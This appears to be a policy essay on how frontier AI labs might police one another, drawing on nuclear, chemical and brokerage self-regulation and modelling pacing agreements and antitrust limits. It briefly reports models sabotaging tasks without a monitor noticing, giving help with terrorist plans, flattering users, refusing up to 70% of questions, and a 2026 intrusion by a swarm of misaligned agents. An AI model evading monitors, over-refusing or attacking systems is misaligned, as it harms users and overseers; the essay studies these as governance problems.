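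Suppose each of 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of an accident that costs the public $10 billion. Insurance pays $0.5 billion, and the reactors' owners pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. A company with one reactor then faces a 0.94% yearly chance of an accident at one of the other 94, and an expected bill of $940,000 a year for those accidents. If peer inspection halved the risk everywhere, that bill would fall by $470,000 a year.

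A company acting alone, however, would have little reason to inspect another company's reactor. Halving the risk at that reactor would save the inspecting company only $5,000 a year, but the owners of all 95 reactors a combined $475,000. A joint body with compulsory dues solves this problem.

Retrospective premiums provide only a modest incentive, even for a joint body. Devanney estimates that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. The company in the example would therefore pay more than twice as much in dues as it saves. But if an accident anywhere also closed every reactor for six months, at a loss of $1 million a day, the company's share of the damage would rise from $100 million to about $280 million. Halving the risk would then save it about $1.3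 million a year, which is more than the dues.

The history of INPO fits this calculation. In an essay on insurance and AI, Reddy argues that INPO arose partly because operators realised they might have to pay for others' negligence. But in 1979 an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor. The claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the $140 million that private insurers had available, so the other operators paid nothing. Operators probably worried much more that the public and the regulator would turn against nuclear power altogether.

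The cap on payments weakens the incentive further for the worst accidents. Under the scheme, a neighbouring operator pays about $166 million per reactor whether an accident does $20 billion of damage or $200 billion.

### A scheme without sanctions

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, chemical companies faced a public reaction much like the one after Three Mile Island. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to accept. Companies largely assessed their own progress. The association did not publish each member's results, and it had no record of expelling companies that fell short.

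In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government, adjusting for each plant's size and type of production. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox argued that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work because nobody punished them for it. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared several trade associations' programmes and found that dirtier companies were more likely to join programmes with no real threat of expulsion.

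Later research was more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. Both studies are observational, so unmeasured differences between the companies could explain part of either result.

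If both findings are right, the likely reason is that companies shared an interest in avoiding another Bhopal, whereas a small increase in pollution attracted little attention and cost money to clean up. Self-regulation by AI labs might similarly do more to prevent a dramatic escape than to correct a gradual decline in their monitoring of models. The association later tightened Responsible Care by requiring members to obtain outside certification.

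### What labs share through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing the AI industry has to a common safety body. Amazon and Meta joined later, but Elon Musk's xAI did not. The Forum funds safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

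Sharing is voluntary, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how it works. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the labs use the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to train cheaper models on their models' answers. This use protects the members' business as well as public safety. American labs warn that such copies may lack safeguards, and officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs the labs billions of dollars a year.

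The three companies can evidently cooperate when they have a common opponent. A lab has little to be ashamed of when it reports an attempt to copy its model, but reporting its own near miss gives rivals something to use against it. In July 2026 Anthropic started to search its test records only after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests it hadn't received a useful warning through the Forum before then.

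### Two labs test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, and OpenAI (2025) describes the other half.

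Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In its largest test, an agent based on Claude played users in awkward or dangerous situations, working from 250 starting prompts. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored the results, in most cases without being told which model had produced them. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on behaviours such as obeying the right instructions, resisting tricks and admitting ignorance.

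| Subject | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Help with misuse (Anthropic's test) | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with crimes such as planning terrorist attacks; o3 was much more careful |
| Flattery (Anthropic's test) | Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree, including Anthropic's own |
| Tricks to get round safeguards (OpenAI's test) | The Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini |
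| Invented facts (OpenAI's test) | The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| Conflicting instructions (OpenAI's test) | The Claude models did best at following the developer's rules when a user tried to override them |

Anthropic found none of the models severely misaligned. It also judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, so it was not simply trying to make a competitor look bad. The labs exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This gave each a chance to ask for gentler wording, though there is no sign of this in either account.

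A rival lab's expertise in testing turned out to be partly specific to its own models. Anthropic had designed its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools it gave them in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic left out o3-pro, a stronger model, because the software couldn't easily run it. In a test of whether a model could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's. But Anthropic attributes most of the gap to differences in how well the models worked with its software, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns.

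The exercise had modest benefits. Bowman and colleagues write that it helped them improve their own tests. OpenAI found some of the scenarios new and useful, but it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified. The labs tested only models already on sale. Neither examined the other's unreleased models, isolation of test agents or handling of alerts, the areas where OpenAI's failures of July 2026 occurred.

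Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much organising. It thought publishing its tests for anyone to use might work better on a large scale.

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating a second round of tests. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations continuing in September over a legally binding agreement, under which each lab would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. Both followed The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose headline fits Ehsan's version better. Neither Rai nor Ehsan mentions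 a completed second round, and the deal as reported would not have covered unreleased models.

### A regulator that its members run

A binding arrangement could copy how the United States regulates stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm that deals with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can reject its rules.

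In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) wants Congress to create a similar body for AI by giving legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum. Labs above a certain size would have to join and fund it. Each would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a new government agency would have the final say on rules and penalties. For example, if a model exceeded a set threshold on a test of biological danger, the lab would have to test it further before release. If the lab released the model without doing so, the body could suspend the model and fine the lab.

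Thomas argues that this would remove the competitive penalty for caution, because every lab would have to meet the same standard. The body could pay market salaries and update minor rules immediately, and the agency would have time to reverse those updates. Both would help with problems that government regulators find hard to solve. But a common standard removes the penalty only for the precautions it covers and only among member labs, which would not include Chinese ones.

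FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas thinks supervisors could watch so few companies more closely, and notes that Bernie Madoff hid a huge fraud among thousands of brokers. But Madoff had also held senior posts in FINRA's predecessor, so his case is also a reason to worry about members helping to run their own regulator. With a dozen labs, every director from a lab would know whose model a vote would suspend, and whether that lab's director would soon be voting on a model from their own lab. It would be safer to leave individual cases to the body's staff and independent directors, and use the labs' people mainly to write the technical rules.

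Three labs are already planning a body of this kind, but without the government supervision. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Two days later Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

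The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled. According to another Chinese report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order before the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three labs to reach agreement within the industry first.

The labs hoped to launch the planned body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* describes plans for it to write guidelines on incident reporting, spell out what labs' voluntary promises require in practice and set qualifications for independent auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself.

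Unless this body gains some power to punish members, it will resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA or INPO. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, will probably not take part in the first round of evaluations, and the founders had not settled who could join. A lab that pays its auditor already has some influence over the result, and under this plan the labs would also help decide who counts as an auditor.

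### Insurance and shared liability for AI

A lab can't lose more than it owns, so under proposals for shared residual liability, the other labs would pay for any damage it couldn't cover. If an accident did $100 billion of damage and the responsible lab could pay only $60 billion, four other labs splitting the rest equally would owe $10 billion each.

This would give each lab a much stronger reason to watch its rivals than Price-Anderson gives a nuclear operator. If a rival has a 1% yearly chance of such an accident, persuading it to halve the risk saves each of the others $50 million a year. The equivalent saving in the nuclear example was $5,000, because the accident was rarer and 95 reactors shared the cost. With a saving this large, one lab might pay for inspections even if the others refused to contribute.

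If such a scheme made the labs share every loss equally from the first dollar, a careless lab would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused and might become more careless. If the scheme instead required each lab to have its rivals' guarantee before it could operate, the rivals could refuse in order to keep a newcomer out. Thomas objects that labs would negotiate such guarantees privately, without any public say in the standards they set for one another. If damage reached trillions of dollars, all the labs together could not pay for it, so everyone else would still bear part of the risk.

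Ordinary insurance against catastrophic AI accidents would be hard to price. According to Reddy, nuclear insurers could estimate risks because reactor designs were fairly stable and past incidents provided data. AI systems change quickly, and there is no record of catastrophic accidents to work from. It may also be hard to prove that a model caused a particular harm if several people acted between its answer and the damage. Even for nuclear accidents, where they have better data, insurers offer only limited cover. Thomas points out that the $500 million available to a nuclear site is less than the $750 million to $2 billion of cover on a single commercial aircraft.

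Insurers can still insist on basic precautions without an exact estimate of the risk. Thomas describes how cyber insurance did little for security for decades, then began to help when insurers required simple measures such as prompt software updates. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a lab that runs hacking tests without live monitoring. Neither OpenAI nor the UK's AI Security Institute had live monitoring for the tests that went wrong in July. This would work only if the lab wanted the insurance or the law required it.

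### What INPO had and AI labs lack

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for the Frontier Model Forum from aviation and nuclear power, and argues that voluntary schemes can serve an important function. However, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) developed in conditions that made cooperation unusually easy.

| Condition | Nuclear operators when INPO began | Frontier labs in 2026 |
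|---|---|---|
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers | Compete for the same customers, staff and investors |
| A serious accident elsewhere | Threatened to close everyone's plants | Could bring strict laws, but also a rival's customers |
| A regulator in the background | Could shut down any plant | The EU can order a model's withdrawal; the US has no specialist regulator with that power |
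| Membership | Every operator | Some leading labs stay outside |
| Shared payment for accidents | Required by law | None |
| Standards of good practice | Similar machines doing the same job for decades | Methods that can change with each new model |

The lack of a regulator probably matters most, given how little INPO achieved at Peach Bottom before the NRC shut the plant down. Congress could create a regulator, and could also make membership and insurance compulsory. It could not easily stop the labs from competing, but peer inspection may work despite competition. INPO survived after about half of America's reactors began selling their electricity on competitive markets around 2000. However, electricity is the same whoever produces it, so operators could teach one another to run a reactor well without helping a rival make a better product.

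Labs could come closer to that position by inspecting one another's operations instead of their models. An engineer from Google could check how Anthropic isolates its test agents, who receives a severe alert and how quickly they can stop a run, without learning how Anthropic trains Claude. INPO's teams similarly look at how people run a plant. A similar inspection of OpenAI in June 2026 might have found the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

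## Whether labs can agree to slow down together

Under a pacing agreement, labs would slow the development of capabilities together so that safety work can catch up. The agreement would assure each lab that its rivals aren't using the delay to overtake it. An engineer sent to check how quickly a rival lab stops a dangerous run could also check whether that lab is training as slowly as it promised.

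Public appeals have not provided that assurance. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was plainly because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

### What an agreement has to settle

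The labs would first have to decide what to limit. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, lists three possibilities that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has raised: the computing power used for training, how labs structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Labs could also limit releases, or stop at an agreed level of capability. Under any of these limits, a lab could still speed up without openly breaking the agreement.

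| What the labs limit | How a lab could get round it | What the others would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Find methods that get more out of the same chips | Use of chips in the lab's data centres |
| Releases | Keep improving the model and use it internally | Public products only |
| AI systems that do AI research | Call capability research "safety work" | What the lab's agents are working on |
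| Capabilities above a threshold | Test weakly, so that the model seems to stay below it | Independent tests of unreleased models |

A limit on releases is the easiest to check, but it would not cover internal prototypes like the one behind the July intrusion. A limit on computing power may gain less time than it appears to. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that a lab devotes to research lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22, partly because the lab keeps installing new chips.

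Breaches are hard to detect even when a lab announces what it is doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that when Anthropic said in November that it had postponed pretraining, nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The post still argues that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share listing documents, and a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. Rivals could use such filings as evidence, but filings rarely give enough detail to show a breach.

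Anthropic wrote in a June essay that a credible pause must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The labs would need to agree on a penalty for breaking the pause, which could be a fine, public exposure or letting everyone else resume. They would also need a plan for labs that never joined.

### When keeping the agreement pays

Suppose two labs choose every quarter whether to slow down or race. The table gives one lab's payoff in billions of dollars, after subtracting its own expected losses from accidents. The other lab faces the same choice.

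| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 10 | 3 |
| Lab races | 14 | 6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both labs prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but if they make this choice only once, both race.

The choice changes if the labs expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose the contest has a 10% chance of ending after each quarter for some outside reason, after which neither lab earns anything more from it. If both keep the agreement, each expects to earn 100 in total. A lab that cheats earns 14 a quarter until its rival finds out, and from then on both race and each earn 6 a quarter. The next table shows the expected totals for this contest and for one with a 40% chance of ending after each quarter.

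| | Contest likely to last (10%) | Contest likely to end soon (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 100 | 25 |
| Cheat, with a 100% chance of discovery each quarter | 68 | 23 |
| Cheat, with a 50% chance | 75 | 26 |
| Cheat, with a 25% chance | 85 | 30 |
| Cheat, with a 10% chance | 102 | 32 |

In the long contest, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above 11% a quarter, so even patchy monitoring would be enough. In the short contest, the chance must be above 67%. This makes an AI agreement harder to sustain, because the people most worried about the speed of AI development often also think the decisive period is close. Labs that expect the race to end soon have more reason to want an agreement, but they also have a stronger incentive to break it.

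A fixed end date causes a similar problem. A lab has nothing to lose by cheating in the last quarter, and a rival that expects this may cheat in the quarter before. Ending the slowdown when the labs have met certain safety conditions would be safer, because nobody would know the end date in advance.

A fine can deter cheating even when the labs don't expect to deal with each other again. With a 25% chance of discovery, any fine above $16 billion would outweigh the $4 billion a lab gains by racing while the other slows down. Labs would struggle to collect that sum from one another, but a government could. The response to a first suspicion should be milder, such as an inspection, because monitoring is sometimes wrong. If monitoring led to a false accusation in one quarter out of 20, and the punishment were a permanent race, an agreement that everyone kept would last only about five years on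 average.

### From a staff letter to a proposed law

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of the leading labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signers, 533 of them from Anthropic and 62 from Meta, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

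The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI, as a company, backed the aim of building these tools. It said in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world would "at some point" need to pace AI.

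By September Amodei thought that point had come, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the July intrusion had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers could now put an extra year or two to good use.

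He proposed three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, who could also verify any promise to slow down. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Other executives supported the general idea more readily than the limits. Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and made the same promise on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they developed. In that case, labs would keep building more dangerous models for internal use.

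Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models, since consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive, like other commercial ones, applies better to products than to internal prototypes. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the labs, had publicly opposed the federal oversight that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wanted. President Trump dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity as a "HOAX", in a reply that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes.

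On 30 November Amodei turned from an agreement among labs to a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his reason: one company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he proposed two limits on speed:

- A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
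- Regulators could block the training or use of a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei left the thresholds to an agency and suggested no values.

Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. If six generations of models separated today's systems from far more dangerous ones, the rule would add 84 days in all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes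 that labs can build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain the second reason, or say whether he would want a pause that included every country.

### What the White House accord commits its signers to

Between Amodei's two essays, the labs signed a joint commitment that doesn't mention speed. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers at length. Each company promises:

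1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

These resemble the three lines of defence in banking, with a board committee on top. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense.

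No one can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. One company could therefore comply with a searching audit and another with a superficial one. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord does include xAI, which has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum.

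In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could nevertheless reduce the risk by improving safety work. They could also help prepare for a pacing agreement, since an auditor who already has access to a lab's training records could later check whether the lab is complying with a speed limit. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments measures how fast the company is developing its models.

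### Three older designs

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. A lab can make this promise alone, so it doesn't have to trust a rival to keep a matching one. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify, and a company under competitive pressure will rarely conclude that a rival does.

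In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme with a more precise trigger. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop developing similar models. The labs then investigate the danger and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A lab that reports a failure loses less ground to its rivals than it would if it stopped alone. But as with reporting duties, a lab could escape the pause by testing less carefully, so someone outside the lab should run the tests.

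The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would reduce the prize for winning. Labs would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1% of world economic output. In the first payoff table, a rule that took half of everything above 10 would cut the reward for racing alone from 14 to 12. In the long contest, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would then fall from 11% to under 6%. The proposed clause would apply only to profits above a trillion dollars a year, so it would do little to reduce competition for next quarter's customers.

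Gan considers a more drastic way to remove the reward for getting ahead, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, and in his model they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without having to promise to. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and whatever they did publish would also reach foreign competitors.

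### The Sherman Act

An effective pacing agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. An agreement between labs to develop or release less could count as limiting output.

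A good safety argument may fail even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

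The risk depends on how firmly the labs bind themselves, as Felstead shows by comparing versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another's product |
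| The labs sign an agreement with one another | High |
| A law requires the pause | Largely disappears |

Notification, verification and penalties make cheating unprofitable, but they also help to prove in court that an agreement exists. Holland & Knight suggests that labs would be legally safer if they invested in safety research together and set their timelines independently. However, each lab would then be as unsure as before about its rivals' speed.

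Former officials of the Justice Department's antitrust division have also defended safety cooperation. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, once the division's policy director, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks such agreements would be protected by a doctrine that permits restrictions on competition when they serve a larger legitimate project.

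A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September may test some of these arguments. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on behalf of other paying customers. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains that the plaintiffs accept a lab's right to slow down by itself but object to rivals agreeing to do so together, which could leave customers with fewer improvements for the same price. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Several executives said they wanted a slower pace, but the statements contain no agreed limit, so the plaintiffs may find it hard to prove a pact.

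Existing antitrust safe harbours would protect only part of a pacing agreement. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and participants who notify the government are liable only for actual damages rather than triple. A shared laboratory for testing safeguards could qualify. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pacing agreement would. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law, so asking Congress to limit the pace of development is much safer legally than agreeing on a limit in private.

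Only some forms of government involvement would help. In 1940, oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. A friendly meeting at the White House would therefore not protect the labs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could issue guidance on which safety agreements they would tolerate, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Congress could grant a narrow exemption, as Amodei hoped, or impose the speed limit itself. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for either to begin its safety work. He is right that a lab can admit evaluators alone, but it cannot set a joint speed limit without the other labs.

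### Cartels, newcomers and China

Some critics think the labs want an exemption for their own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called it a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Suppose two labs each spend $20 billion a year on training. If they agree to halve this, each saves $10 billion, whether or not anyone becomes safer. One way to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel would be to check whether the savings go into safety work.

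An agreement about safety can also make products worse. Carmakers in Europe worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI labs could likewise turn a shared safety standard into a maximum. This would be harder if the agreement set only minimum precautions, did not cover prices, and gave an independent body the right to publish its findings.

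Newer companies fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. The French lab Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment to push for regulation that favours them. A limit on the most capable models should help newer companies in one respect, by holding back the leaders while others catch up. But if nobody may pass the limit, newcomers can never overtake the leaders, who keep their customers and money. A rule that lets a lab continue once it has proved its model safe also favours companies that can afford large safety teams. Amodei would exempt smaller companies from the law he proposes, which would reduce their costs but wouldn't help a company that is about to reach the frontier.

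The hardest objection is that labs outside the agreement, above all those in China, could catch up. If American labs were eight months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in 16 months. It would last longer if Chinese labs depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy. Amodei wants to preserve the lead by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft and copying of models. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, so the objection is weaker than it sounds.

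These restrictions make Amodei's third step harder, because he is asking China to cooperate with a plan that is partly meant to keep it behind. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Warnings sent through it can reach labs that would never join an American agreement, though it doesn't limit how fast any lab works.
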